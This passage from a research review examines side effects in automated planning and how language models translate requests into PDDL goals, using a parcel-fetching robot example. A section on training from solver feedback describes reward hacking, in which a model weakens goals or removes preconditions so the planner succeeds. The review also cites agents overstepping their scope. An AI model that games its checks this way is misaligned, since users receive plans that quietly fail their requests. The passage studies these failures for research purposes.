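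Effects that everyone likes may be rare in a shared environment. Klassen and colleagues describe a robot that ends its plan still holding a screwdriver, which is convenient for the robot but gets in the way of anyone else who needs one. Effects can also help other agents by accident. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* includes a blocks example in which the simplest way to put a white block on a grey one also clears the top of a black block. Another agent that wanted the black block clear would then have its goal satisfied without acting.

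The score for goal side effects adds up the goals that agents can no longer reach and gives no credit for goals that have become easier or newly possible. For example, a cleaner who cannot open doors could enter the storeroom after the five-action plan, but that would not offset the guard's inability to arm the alarm. Fluent side effects include both welcome and unwelcome changes, so a plan with fewer of them may have left out a change that people would have liked.

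### Changes undone before the plan ends

Fluent side effects depend only on the first and last states. If the robot opens the door and shuts it again, the open door does not count as a side effect, however long it stood open. Klassen and McIlraith discuss a shopping trip in which the agent leaves the house door open, buys groceries, comes home and locks up. Anyone could have entered the house for most of the trip, but this is not a fluent side effect because the door is locked at both the start and the end.

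They suggest adding up the distance from the initial state over every state that the plan passes through:

Σ d(δ(I, a₁, …, aᵢ), I), for i = 1 to k,

where a₁, …, aₖ are the plan's actions and d measures how much two states differ. The modeller chooses d. If d is the number of fluents outside the goal that differ from their initial values, the parcel plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Fluent side effects at the end | States with the door open | Summed distance |
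|---|---|---|---|
| Five actions, door left open | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Six actions, door shut last | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Six actions, door shut before the parcel goes down | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| Eight actions, door shut behind the robot each time | 1 | 4 | 25 |

The plan that never shuts the door has the lowest sum, because longer plans have more terms to add up and holding the parcel counts as a change just as the open door does. Klassen and McIlraith mention that the sum could instead break ties between plans with equally few side effects at the end. Here it would favour the plan that shuts the door last, which is the wrong choice for a refrigerated storeroom. Counting only the states with the door open would not help much, because the eight-action plan would then tie with a six-action one. Each state counts once, however long the robot spends in it.

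Recording the event in a new fluent works better. Sikes et al. and Mechergui and Sreedharan both note that extra fluents can record, in the final state, information about how the plan reached it. For the refrigerated storeroom, the modeller could add a fluent `store-warmed` that becomes true if the robot picks up the parcel while the door is open. No action would delete it. Both six-action plans then end with an additional side effect, and the eight-action plan does not. But the modeller has to foresee the problem and edit the domain file.

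Goal and policy side effects also miss temporary harm, because they assume that other agents act only after the plan is over. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a worker who takes a tool from a shared shed, soon finishes with it and carries it around for the rest of the shift. Others who need the tool have to wait, even though it is back in the shed by evening. Similarly, a guard who tries to arm the alarm while the robot is fetching the parcel will fail, and none of the scores for the six-action plans will reflect that.

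### The user's own later plans

Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do other tasks in the same environment later. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box, it can no longer put flowers in the vase. They aim to preserve the acting agent's own abilities. Klassen and colleagues include this case, since the same agent may act next, but they warn that preserving only its abilities is not enough. For example, a tall robot may put an object on a high shelf that it can still reach but shorter agents cannot.

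The parcel robot can get from any of its 12 reachable states to any other, so nothing it does has a goal side effect on itself. But suppose the guard is the user, who arms the alarm by phone every evening and cannot shut the door remotely. The five-action plan then has a goal side effect on the user.

That person may not have thought about the alarm when asking for the parcel. Such a lost goal can therefore point to an unstated constraint that the user would recognise immediately if someone mentioned it. This evidence is not conclusive, because people also give up options knowingly. For example, someone who asks for an omelette does not mind that the same eggs can no longer be boiled.

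A user can lose knowledge as well as options. In *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith call an unintended change to what agents know or believe an epistemic side effect. The user knew that the storeroom door was shut, but no longer knows this after the five-action plan runs. The parcel domain has no fluents for beliefs, so its planner cannot represent this effect.

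Later plans can also interfere with each other. Klassen and colleagues call their treatment "somewhat myopic" because it considers only the goal that comes immediately after the plan. A robot with enough charge for two errands might use half of it fetching the parcel by a long route. It could then do either errand but not both. This loss would count as a side effect under the definition only if H included the two errands together as a single goal. Krakovna and colleagues expect that protecting simple future tasks will usually protect combinations of them too, as it does with two vases that the robot leaves unbroken, but this fails when the tasks draw on the same limited resource.

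## Whether a request carries constraints that it does not state

The parcel's owner asked the robot to bring it to the hall and did not mention the door. A translator that writes `parcel-in-hall` and nothing else has covered every word of that request. There is nevertheless an argument that the translation is wrong:

1. Speakers leave out what they expect any listener to supply.
2. The expectation that the listener will leave other things alone is usually among the things they leave out.
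3. A translation should preserve what the speaker conveyed, including what went unsaid.
4. So a goal that omits this expectation is an unfaithful translation.

If the argument is right, the open door is the translator's mistake; otherwise the translation was correct, and something other than the translator has to prevent the door from being left open.

### Why speakers leave things out

The philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) supports the first premise. It describes conversation as a cooperative activity with maxims that people normally follow. Under the two maxims of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Grice wrote as though people talked only to exchange information, but added that the scheme should also cover directing the actions of others, which includes making requests.

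Grice had doubts about the maxim against saying too much, since extra information might only waste time. But it can also mislead hearers, who may look for a particular point in it. "Bring the parcel, and shut the storeroom door afterwards" suggests that this door is special. If the owner also mentioned the lights, the shelves and the other parcels, a human helper would start to wonder whether something had gone wrong before.

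*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. A user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space expects it to spare active projects and files that have no backup. According to *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), software developers also hope that language models will fill the gaps in their prompts with common sense, as a person would.

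This explains why a speaker may omit a wish, but it is harder to show that the request still conveys it. Grice used the term "conversational implicature" for something a speaker conveys without saying it. In one of his examples, a motorist says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the motorist can infer that it is, or may be, open. A remark carries an implicature only if the hearer has to attribute the unstated thought to the speaker to see the remark as cooperative, and the speaker expects the hearer to be able to work this out.

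The constraint about the door does not pass this test. Someone with no wishes about the door could cooperatively say "Bring the parcel", so the helper need not attribute any to the owner. A helper who shuts the door does so because of background knowledge about storerooms and other people's property. The expectation that the parcel will arrive in one piece also comes from background knowledge rather than a hint in the request.

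The owner may therefore have left something unsaid out of indifference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that developers may leave a behaviour out of a prompt because they don't care about it. Other users have never considered the matter. Mechergui and Sreedharan remark that people who ask for tea wouldn't think to specify that it should contain water, because they can't imagine it being made any other way. The researchers expect a general question such as "Is that all you want?" to fail for this reason, although the user could easily answer a question about water. Such a user wants water in the tea, but isn't counting on the listener to infer that from the request.

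Ordinary speech offers some evidence that people hold the expectation by default. A speaker can cancel an implicature. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, someone mentions the garage and adds that they don't know whether it is open. "Bring the parcel, and you can leave the door open" is similar. It sounds like permission, which would have little point if the helper were already free to leave the door open.

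The expectation seems real, whether or not it is an implicature in Grice's sense, but its content is vague. Grice observes that what a speaker implies is often indeterminate, because several suppositions would make sense of the remark and the list of them may be open-ended. A helper can cope with a vague wish to leave the place in order, but a translator has to turn it into particular fluents.

### Goals with all else equal

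The second premise needs separate support, since people could leave many things unsaid without having this expectation. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) offer a reading of goals that looks promising. They object that an ordinary planning goal gives no basis for choosing among the plans that reach it. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how good the bananas are, how long they took to get and whether the monkey slipped on a peel. Many of these outcomes are worse than many outcomes without bananas.

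Having a goal therefore cannot mean preferring every outcome that satisfies it to every outcome that does not. Wellman and Doyle propose that a goal is a fact that someone prefers to its opposite when all else is equal. Let γ be the goal and b a description of everything else about the outcome. Then γ is a goal if, for every b,

(γ, b) ≽ (¬γ, b)

whenever both outcomes are possible. The sign ≽ means "is at least as good as".

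Take a simplified world with two fluents: P, the parcel is in the hall, and D, the door is open. If P is false, the parcel is in the storeroom. The goal P gives two comparisons:

(P, ¬D) ≽ (¬P, ¬D)

(P, D) ≽ (¬P, D)

Both comparisons hold for each of these two owners. One keeps food in a refrigerated storeroom, and the other is about to push a trolley through the doorway. The numbers measure how much each owner values each outcome.

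| Outcome | Owner with food | Owner with trolley |
|---|---|---|
| parcel in hall, door shut | 3 | 3 |
| parcel in hall, door open | −2 | 4 |
| parcel in storeroom, door shut | 0 | 0 |
| parcel in storeroom, door open | −5 | 1 |

The robot starts with the parcel in the storeroom and the door shut, a state both owners value at 0. Both value the outcome of the six-action plan, which shuts the door again, at 3. The owner with the trolley values the outcome of the five-action plan at 4, but the owner with the food values it at −2 and would have preferred the robot to do nothing. Wellman and Doyle make the general point that achieving a goal need not be an improvement, because it can have bad consequences for other things.

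Under their reading, one plan ranks above another only if it achieves every goal the other achieves and both leave everything outside the goals in the same state. The two parcel plans differ in D, so the request does not rank them, and it does not require the robot to shut the door. The two owners would in fact rank the plans differently.

Of the two plans, only the one that restores the door is certain, given the request alone, to leave the owner no worse off than before. That is a good reason for a cautious assistant to leave other things as they were when it knows nothing more about the user, but it does not show that the user conveyed a wish about the door.

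The meaning of "all else equal" also depends on how someone describes the outcomes. Wellman and Doyle consider a person who prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain but not otherwise. Neither wearing the coat nor going without it is a goal, because the preference reverses with the weather. But wearing the coat becomes a goal under an artificial choice of attributes that allows only the rainy outcomes to be compared. They suggest looking for a more fundamental goal, such as being dry, or making the goal conditional. A shut door may be like the raincoat, since the first owner ultimately wants cold food.

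The definition gives a trivial result for the seven-fluent version of the parcel problem. If `parcel-in-hall` becomes false while every other fluent keeps its value, the parcel is in neither room and the gripper is empty. No reachable state matches this description, so there is nothing to compare, and both `parcel-in-hall` and its negation count as goals. Using a single variable for the parcel's position avoids this.

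Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, combines statements of preference with judgements about what is normal, and derives goals from both. The conclusions are defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn them. This is closer to how people treat a storeroom door, because a helper would normally shut it, but not after hearing about the trolley.

### Requests that permit disturbance

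"Clear the table" does not mention plates, but every plate on the table has to move, and the contents of the sink or cupboards have to change. A translator that added the constraint "everything else stays as it was" would make the request impossible to carry out. Other requests allow some side effects but not others. Someone who asks a robot to find their keys probably accepts that it will lift the sofa cushions, but not that it will take up the floorboards.

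*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) quotes a passage in which Amodei and colleagues discuss two ways to interpret a task X. One is "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", and the other is to perform X while avoiding side effects as far as possible. The two interpretations lead to much the same behaviour in the parcel example, but they may differ in the table example, where a robot that avoids every unnecessary change might stack the dirty plates on the floor beside the table.

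Common-sense constraints differ between people. One household may shut its inside doors to save heat, while another keeps them open for the cat. When Sirdeshmukh and Wetter wrote test scenarios with hidden requirements, two independent experts reviewed each scenario, partly to check that other people would share the writer's expectations. Yang and colleagues found no fixed set of requirements for any task, because developers and settings have different priorities. They kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators considered it important, which is a much weaker test than whether every listener would assume it.

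A translator that guesses can therefore guess wrongly. An added fact can make the task impossible, as `seal-intact` does when there is no back entrance. If the translator adds "door shut" for the owner with the trolley, the robot shuts the door in the trolley's path, and the goal file looks as though the owner asked for this. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* tested how well language models name users' full goals, and between 3% and 82% of the answers contained facts that the user did not want, depending on the model, the prompt and the domain.

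### Six causes of incomplete goals

Grice's maxims concern people who count on their listener, but goals also come out incomplete for other reasons. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise list six. They were writing about learned planning models, which a program infers from data, but most of the list applies just as well when a language model writes the goal. In the parcel problem, the causes could look like this:

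| Cause | In the parcel problem |
|---|---|
| The person does not realise that the side effect can happen | The owner doesn't know that the robot leaves doors open |
| The person misunderstands what the fluents refer to | The owner takes `door-open` to mean "unlocked" |
| The person does not know which fluents exist | The owner doesn't know that a goal can mention the door |
| The model has no fluent for the side effect | The robot's wheels scratch the floor |
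| The model wrongly treats the side effect as impossible | The domain file treats the door as self-closing |
| The person expects the system to use common sense | The owner assumes that anyone would shut the door |

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise note that untrained people may want a system to respect social norms as another person would, and that generating goals from natural-language instructions might raise this expectation further. This is a conjecture in a position paper, without a user study to support it, but it is plausible. People who write PDDL by hand know that they are using a formal language, while people who type a sentence and get a fluent reply have some reason to expect the system to take account of everyday things such as doors. If the conjecture is right, people will leave more constraints unstated as translators get better at English.

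Of the listed causes, only expecting common sense fits the argument about faithful translation. An owner who does not know that the robot leaves doors open, or that the domain has a fluent for the door, may well want the door shut but has not conveyed this to anybody. A language model could still help, because it receives the domain file, which the owner may never have seen, and has general information about what robots can do to doors and vases. But if the model used that information to add the door to the goal, it would be doing something closer to advising the owner than to translating.

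Klassen, McIlraith and Muise also explain why planning researchers seldom had to face the problem. People who build planning problems by hand have often developed the domain and the goal together. The two are then "in harmony", meaning that the goal covers exactly those parts of the modelled state that the designer wants changed or kept, and the actions may have only the effects that matter for that goal. A designer who includes a door in the domain has to think about doors, as the writer of the 1998 briefcase example had to think about the paycheck.

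The standard competition benchmarks also assume that the goal specifies everything anyone wants from the modelled state. Under that assumption, a valid plan cannot violate an unstated wish, so planners could do well on these benchmarks for years without anyone learning how they treat wishes that the goal omits.

The explanation is plausible, although the paper does not check how many old domains were in harmony. It also fits translation pipelines such as the one for game testing, where the expert who thought about the fluents is no longer the person with the wishes.

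### Who should protect the door

Someone can agree that the owner wants the door shut and still deny that the translator should add this to the goal. On this view, the translator should write only what the user said, and protection should come from the planner, from standing rules for the building, or from a step where the user confirms the plan.

This approach lets users check a literal goal against their own words, whereas an added fact is a guess that looks like an instruction. A standing rule applies equally to every request, and the building's manager can read it and change it. A language model's guesses are less dependable. Yang and colleagues found that its success with unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as its success with stated ones. The planner also has the initial state, which some translators never see. A rule can cover what happens during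 the plan as well as at the end. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise themselves suggest that researchers build knowledge bases of typical preferences and social norms, which planning algorithms would use to augment the stated goal.

Research on AI agents outside planning has led to similar advice. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 48 computer tasks in a fully specified version and in six versions with ambiguous or missing information, using five models and four kinds of agent software. When the constraints were unclear or missing, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. The size of the drop in compliance partly reflects the design, because the environments contained restricted tools that an agent could misuse. Still, completing a task was clearly no sign that an agent had respected the task's constraints. Huang and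 colleagues advise users to make constraints explicit.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents that manage software infrastructure, recommends naming the exact target of an action. It also recommends keeping a human in the loop for shared systems such as deployment and traffic control, where agents overstepped the intended scope at rates of 60% to 77%.

These results are good evidence against relying on agents to fill in constraints, but weaker evidence for relying on users, who can state only the rules they have thought about. Stating more requirements in a prompt can also lower models' accuracy on them, by as much as 19% in experiments by Yang and colleagues.

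Researchers who evaluate agents also disagree about whether to blame the agent or the prompt when an agent misses an unstated constraint. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) notes in its evaluation instructions that users commonly give only the task and leave out safety constraints, and it treats an agent's failure to infer these constraints as a source of incorrect actions. By contrast, Yao, Wang and colleagues, who audit tests of coding agents in *TESTJACK* (2026), blamed the prompt in one task where many agents' programs failed on file names containing a colon. The prompt asked for output to go to named files but did not make clear that the names could contain one.

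They do hold agents to some unstated requirements, those that follow from the prompt and the documented behaviour of the existing software. The same standard seems sensible for the door. If the building has a written rule that storeroom doors stay shut, the owner should not have to repeat it with every request, but if shutting doors is only the owner's habit, it is fairer to expect the owner to mention it or the system to ask.

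The literal goal is still not adequate on its own. A person who translates "Bring the parcel" into French can leave out the wish about the door, because a French helper has much the same expectations as an English one, but a planner does not supply them. Whether the translator can safely leave the wish out therefore depends on what comes after the translation. LLM+P sends the goal straight to a classical planner, with no standing rules and no confirmation, so nothing later in the process can restore a wish that the translator dropped. The same goal would do no harm in a building with a working rule about doors.

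Even with good rules, the translator has to convey more than a list of facts to achieve, because it is the only component that reads the user's sentence. "You can leave the door open" lifts a constraint rather than requesting an open door. "Clear the table" also lifts a constraint if there is a rule against moving the crockery. A conjunctive goal cannot express a permission, so if the translator writes only such goals, the planner will go on applying a rule that the user has waived.

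## What tests of translated goals show about lost conditions

Researchers have mostly tested whether language models preserve stated conditions when translating English into PDDL. They give a model an English description and check whether its PDDL still contains everything in the description. These studies do not measure what happens to wishes that a user never expressed, but they are still relevant because the usual checks miss the loss of even stated conditions. If a check misses the omission of a stated condition such as "leave the door shut", it will also miss that omission when the user never mentioned the door.

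### What each test can detect

Suppose the parcel domain has a fluent `door-shut`, and the owner says, "Bring the parcel to the hall and leave the door shut." A faithful goal contains both `parcel-in-hall` and `door-shut`, but the translator writes only `parcel-in-hall`. Five tests might catch the mistake.

The weakest test is a parser, which checks that the file is well-formed PDDL. A goal that has lost one of its two facts is still well formed, so the file passes. Rosa and colleagues also run a program that checks whether the file uses the domain's predicates correctly. The file passes this check too, because the remaining fact is valid.

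The planner and VAL do not catch the mistake either. Dropping a fact from a goal does not rule out any plan, so the planner still finds one, the five-action plan that leaves the door open. VAL checks plans only against the PDDL files, so it accepts this one.

A language-model critic is the first test to check the file against the owner's request, and it should detect that the door condition is missing. The strictest test compares the file with a reference, a problem file that the makers of a benchmark consider correct. Here the reference contains `door-shut` and the translation does not, so the translation correctly fails the test.

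Suppose the owner wants the door shut but says only "Bring the parcel to the hall." A reference based on that sentence contains just `parcel-in-hall`.

| Test | Door mentioned, goal omits it | Door not mentioned, goal omits it | Door not mentioned, goal includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file parses | pass | pass | pass |
| A plan exists | pass | pass | pass |
| The plan validates | pass | pass | pass |
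| A critic accepts the file | should fail | pass | probably pass |
| The goal matches the reference | fail | pass | fail |

If the owner does not mention the door, a goal that omits it passes every test. A translator that correctly guesses the owner's wish about the door fails the reference test, because its goal is stricter than the reference. The critic of Rosa and colleagues would probably accept the stricter goal, since it is instructed not to reject extra facts that are consistent with the requested outcome.

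Planetarium, PlanBench and AutoPlanBench, three benchmarks that researchers often use for translation, start from formal planning problems and use templates or conversion rules to produce English descriptions. Each description therefore covers what the reference requires, and there is no user who might want anything more. As a result, these benchmarks don't measure how well models recover unstated wishes. A benchmark could measure this by including a condition such as `door-shut` in the reference and leaving it out of the request.

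### How Planetarium compares goals

Comparing two goals fact by fact is too strict, because goals that list different facts can be equivalent. In the parcel domain, the gripper is always empty when the parcel is in the hall, so {`parcel-in-hall`} and {`parcel-in-hall`, `hand-empty`} are satisfied by the same reachable final states. A fair test should treat them as the same goal.

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, developed a test that does this. They call two planning problems equivalent if some one-to-one renaming f of their facts turns one problem into the other. The renaming has to preserve the possible states, the initial state and the actions. It must also satisfy

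S_g² = { {f(p) : p ∈ s} : s ∈ S_g¹ },

where S_g¹ and S_g² are the sets of goal states of the two problems. This condition compares the final states that the goals accept, however the goals are written.

A program can't easily list all those states, so Zuo and colleagues compare graphs instead:

1. The program draws one graph for the initial state and one for the goal. Every object and every fact is a node, and edges connect each fact to the objects it mentions.
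2. A function called `fullySpecify` completes the goal by adding every fact that is true in all the goal states reachable from the initial state.
3. The program joins the two graphs of each problem and looks for a one-to-one matching between the nodes of the two problems that preserves all labels and connections.

If the request doesn't specify which objects to use, as in "make a tower of height 3", the program compares the initial graphs and the goal graphs separately, so any choice of blocks can pass.

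The completed goal is the intersection of all reachable goal states:

C(G) = ⋂ {s : s is reachable from I and G ⊆ s}.

The four reachable goal states of the parcel problem differ only in the robot's position and whether the door is open. C(G) is therefore {`parcel-in-hall`, `hand-empty`}, and the completed goal still allows the door to be open or shut.

This completion takes the intersection of the reachable goal states, so it adds only facts that are true at the end of every valid plan. It can never supply an unstated constraint that a valid plan might violate, because the required fact would be false in at least one of those states.

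In Planetarium's Gripper domain, a robot carries balls between rooms. Zuo and colleagues observe that a ball could end up in any room if the goal doesn't specify its final position, so their function leaves that position open. Suppose the reference asks only for ball 1 to be in room 2, while ball 2 starts in room 1. A translator that adds "ball 2 stays in room 1" has changed the set of goal states, and the test marks its answer as wrong. When Planetarium requires something to stay the same, that requirement is part of the task. For example, one Blocks World task is to swap the bottom blocks of two towers and leave the rest of the structure unchanged.

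In general, completing a goal is hard. A fact belongs to C(G) exactly when no plan reaches G with that fact false, so checking each fact means showing that a planning problem has no solution. Zuo and colleagues avoid this by writing rules by hand for Blocks World, Gripper and a simplified version of Floor Tile, in which robots paint tiles. In Blocks World, for example, if the goal specifies what is above every block, a block with no stated support must be on the table. Other domains need their own rules, which is why many translation studies compare lists of facts instead.

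When Zuo and colleagues tested GPT-4o without worked examples, 96.1% of its problem files parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. Solvability is therefore weak evidence that a translation is correct. The gap of about 70 points includes more than lost goal conditions, because the comparison also covers the initial state and many errors came from models declaring object types that the domain did not have.

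The 24.8% figure is also out of date. Rosa and colleagues gave newer models problems from the same benchmark and allowed up to three attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.7 produced an equivalent file for all 60 problems, and GPT-5.5 did so for 93% of the 59 it completed. Current models can evidently preserve what a Planetarium description states, at least in these three familiar domains.

### Requests written by people

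Balyo and colleagues tested translation in the other direction, starting from requests that people had written. Employees of their company wrote 90 goals for eight domains, four from planning competitions and four modelled on video games. Most of the goals came from people who had no experience with PDDL and had not seen the domain files. Of the 90 goals, 45 could not be expressed in their domain, such as "jump ten times" in a shooter whose model covers only weapons, ammunition and health. The correct response to these goals was to say so.

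Six models from 2025 gave correct answers for 92% (GPT-4.1) to 96% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the goals. A program accepted any goal identical to a reference, and a PDDL expert reviewed the rest and could accept goals that differed from the reference.

Most of the errors were about whether a goal could be expressed. Each model wrote PDDL for two to four goals that could not be expressed and refused to translate up to three that could. Subtracting these errors from the total leaves at most two wrongly translated expressible goals per model, so by this measure the models rarely lost a stated condition.

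However, the requests were not a hard test of side effects. Those for the competition domains specify the outcome in detail, for instance which car should stand at which curb. The video game requests come from testers, who have little reason to care what else happens in the game. A tester who asks to "Eliminate bot b1" probably doesn't mind how much ammunition it takes.

One tester wanted to check that going through a portal would not reduce the player's health, but this request was among the inexpressible ones. Another request, "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible", counted as expressible even though the models could answer only with a `:goal` clause, which cannot express a preference for speed. That preference belongs in the metric.

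The prompt's request for "as few expressions and predicates as necessary" gives even a model that has thought of the door a reason to leave `door-shut` out. The prompt also tells models to avoid quantifiers, which adds to the problem. In a building with many doors, the compact way to require them all to be shut is a quantified condition:

```
(forall (?d - door) (shut ?d))
```

Without it, the model has to write one fact for each door, which conflicts with the request for few expressions.

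Balyo and colleagues report that language models wrote correct goals more consistently when asked for simplicity. Short goals also leave less room for conditions that a model has invented. But "correct" here means faithful to the stated request, and they did not measure how the simplicity instruction affects unstated constraints. Doing so would require comparing prompts with and without the instruction on requests with known unstated wishes.

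Asking for longer goals would not necessarily help. In their prompt, Rosa and colleagues ask for complete and explicit goal facts but forbid requirements that the description and domain do not imply. A model that follows this prompt might add `hand-empty` but would still have no clear permission to add `door-shut`.

### Training on solver success

Training can push a model towards incomplete goals much harder than a prompt can. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used a planner's results to train a model that read English planning tasks and wrote both the domain file and the problem file. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. In the simplest version, the model earned a reward of 1 if the files were valid and the planner Fast Downward found a plan within 60 seconds, and 0 otherwise.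 This method is attractive because nobody has to write correct PDDL examples for the training.

The weakness is that the reward depends only on the files and not on the request. Let G be a faithful goal and G′ a weaker one with some facts missing, so that G′ ⊂ G. Every plan for G is also a plan for G′. If the planner has enough time, then

reward(G′) ≥ reward(G).

The weaker goal gets a higher reward whenever the full goal has no plan, perhaps because the model made a mistake in one of the actions, and it can also get a higher reward when the full goal would take too long to solve. The full goal never gets a higher reward for solvability, so the model has an incentive to drop facts but not to keep them. In the extreme case, a goal that is already true at the start gets the full reward with an empty plan. Because the model also writes the domain file, it can make tasks easier by removing preconditions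 as well.

Zhang and colleagues tested for lost conditions on four domains from PlanBench. For every solvable output, a checker not used in training compared the goal, objects and actions with a reference. The table gives their results for LLM+P, training on solver success alone, and their own three-role method. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| | LLM+P | Solver success alone | Three roles |
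|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a solvable output | 35.5% | 39.8% | 70.8% |
| Tasks with a solvable and faithful output | 28.3% | 25.6% | 66.3% |
| Unfaithful share of solvable outputs | 20.4% | 35.7% | 6.4% |
| Goal weakening as a share of unfaithful outputs | 31.2% | 38.4% | 18.6% |
| Weakened goals as a share of solvable outputs | 6.4% | 13.7% | 1.2% |

Training on solver success produced more solvable files than LLM+P but fewer faithful ones, so a test of solvability alone would have suggested that the training had helped. Goal weakening was the most common fault after this training, and omitted constraints accounted for another 15.3% of the unfaithful outputs. The rest had faulty object types or actions.

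In this comparison, LLM+P used GPT-4o, while Zhang and colleagues trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The difference in models explains little of the result, because LLM+P had an unfaithful share of 22.1% with Qwen2.5-7B, close to its share with GPT-4o.

In the three-role method, one model acts as Actor, Judge and Editor. The Actor writes the files, the Judge predicts whether the planner will succeed, and the Editor uses the planner's error messages to repair failed files, up to five times. The Actor's reward is the planner's verdict plus 0.3 times the Judge's score.

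It is not obvious why this should make goals more faithful, because the Judge learns only from the planner's verdicts. Yet the Judge's average score was 0.76 for faithful solvable outputs and 0.48 for unfaithful ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that because the roles share most parameters, it is harder for the Actor to learn shortcuts without also changing how the model judges and repairs files. Their proof makes the strong assumption that training the Judge and the Editor constrains every direction in the shared parameters.

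They also prove a bound on the Judge's expected error as a measure of correctness:

E|s − C| ≤ ε + δ.

Here s is the Judge's score, C is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if not, and δ is the Judge's error in predicting the planner's verdict. ε bounds how often the planner's verdict differs from C. The bound is reassuring only if ε is small, and goal weakening is one cause of a large ε.

The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from the experiments. Without the Judge, the unfaithful share rose to 33.3%, which suggests that the Judge matters a great deal. The size of its effect is less certain because the paper's results for this version, which combines the Actor and Editor, are inconsistent. On the Blocks World tasks with disguised names, one table lists a faithful success rate of 13%, while another lists a success rate of zero.

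GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B both date from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. But a reward for solvability gives any model the same incentive to weaken goals, and a more capable model might find ways to do so more easily. The reward also discourages models from adding unstated constraints. If a translator adds `door-shut` when the instructions don't mention it, this can make the problem harder to solve but not easier.

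### Accepted files and matching files

Rosa and colleagues compare the tests within one system. The system accepts a file only if it passes every test that needs no reference, including the critic. After any repairs, they compare the final files with references in two ways. The structural comparison requires the same objects, initial facts, goal facts and metric, but ignores names and order. The equivalence test comes from Planetarium and works only for the domains Planetarium supports.

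The table shows the results for prompts without a worked example. The AutoPlanBench problems are about depots, logistics and satellites. The PDDL 2.1 problems involve time or numbers, and all of them have a metric.

| Model | Problems | Accepted | Equivalent to reference | Structural match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Planetarium | 50.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | AutoPlanBench | 41.7% | no test | 56.7% |
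| GPT-4.1 mini | PDDL 2.1 | 50.0% | no test | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Planetarium | 100% | 93.2% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | AutoPlanBench | 100% | no test | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | PDDL 2.1 | 98.3% | no test | 6.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | Planetarium | 100% | 100% | 76.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | AutoPlanBench | 93.2% | no test | 61.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | PDDL 2.1 | 93.3% | no test | 25.0% |

The system accepted nearly all the PDDL 2.1 files written by the newer models, but few matched the reference, which does not necessarily make them wrong. In the Planetarium results, every file by Opus 4.7 was equivalent to its reference, yet almost a quarter failed the structural comparison because they described the same problem with a different list of facts. There is no equivalence test for the PDDL 2.1 problems, so nobody knows how many of those mismatches are also harmless.

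Adding one worked example from the same domain to the prompt raised GPT-5.5's structural matches on the AutoPlanBench problems from 66.7% to 98.3%. The example probably taught the model the references' writing conventions more than the meaning of the descriptions. An example helped much less on PDDL 2.1, where GPT-5.5 reached 13.3% and Opus 4.7 fell slightly to 21.7%.

Some mismatches involve lost conditions. In one case that Rosa and colleagues describe, a rover has to sample soil at a distant waypoint and send the data to a lander. The description also says to "minimize the recharge counter". GPT-4.1 mini wrote a goal about the soil data and set the counter to zero at the start, but left out the metric for minimizing it. The file still passed every test that doesn't need a reference: it parsed, the planner solved it, and both VAL and the critic accepted the plan.

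Rosa and colleagues checked the critic by hand on 24 outputs, with GPT-4.1 mini as both translator and critic. Its verdict agreed with theirs in 13 cases. Of the 12 files it accepted, three were unfaithful to the description, and of the 12 it rejected, eight were faithful. In one false alarm, it reported a contradiction because a crate was "clear" while standing on another crate, although "clear" only means that nothing is on top. The sample is small, and the researchers chose it to cover different kinds of cases, so it does not give reliable error rates. They did not report a similar check for the newer models, whose critics accepted almost everything.

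A poor critic can also make correct files wrong. On the AutoPlanBench problems, 66.7% of GPT-4.1 mini's first attempts matched the reference structurally, but only 56.7% of its final files did, because the repair loop led the model to change some files that were already right.

Better critics should catch more omissions like the missing metric, but not the unmentioned door, because the critic is prompted not to speculate about "hidden intent". Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that most of their descriptions are fairly formal, and they leave underspecified requests and common-sense inference to future work.

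### The missing count of side effects

No study appears to have counted the side effects of plans made for translated PDDL goals. Existing studies count files that differ from a reference, which is only loosely related to side effects. If a translated goal omits the condition that the robot ends in the hall, the plan may still leave the robot there. A goal that matches its reference can also lead to a plan that leaves a door open, if the reference doesn't require the door to be closed.

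A program could do part of such a count by running each plan in a trusted version of the domain and listing its fluent side effects. It could do the same for a plan made from the reference goal, to separate changes that the translation caused from those that would have happened anyway. Rosa and colleagues propose a related test of whether plans for the generated problem also work for the reference problem. Deciding which changes are unwanted is harder. The references don't contain that information, so people would have to supply it.

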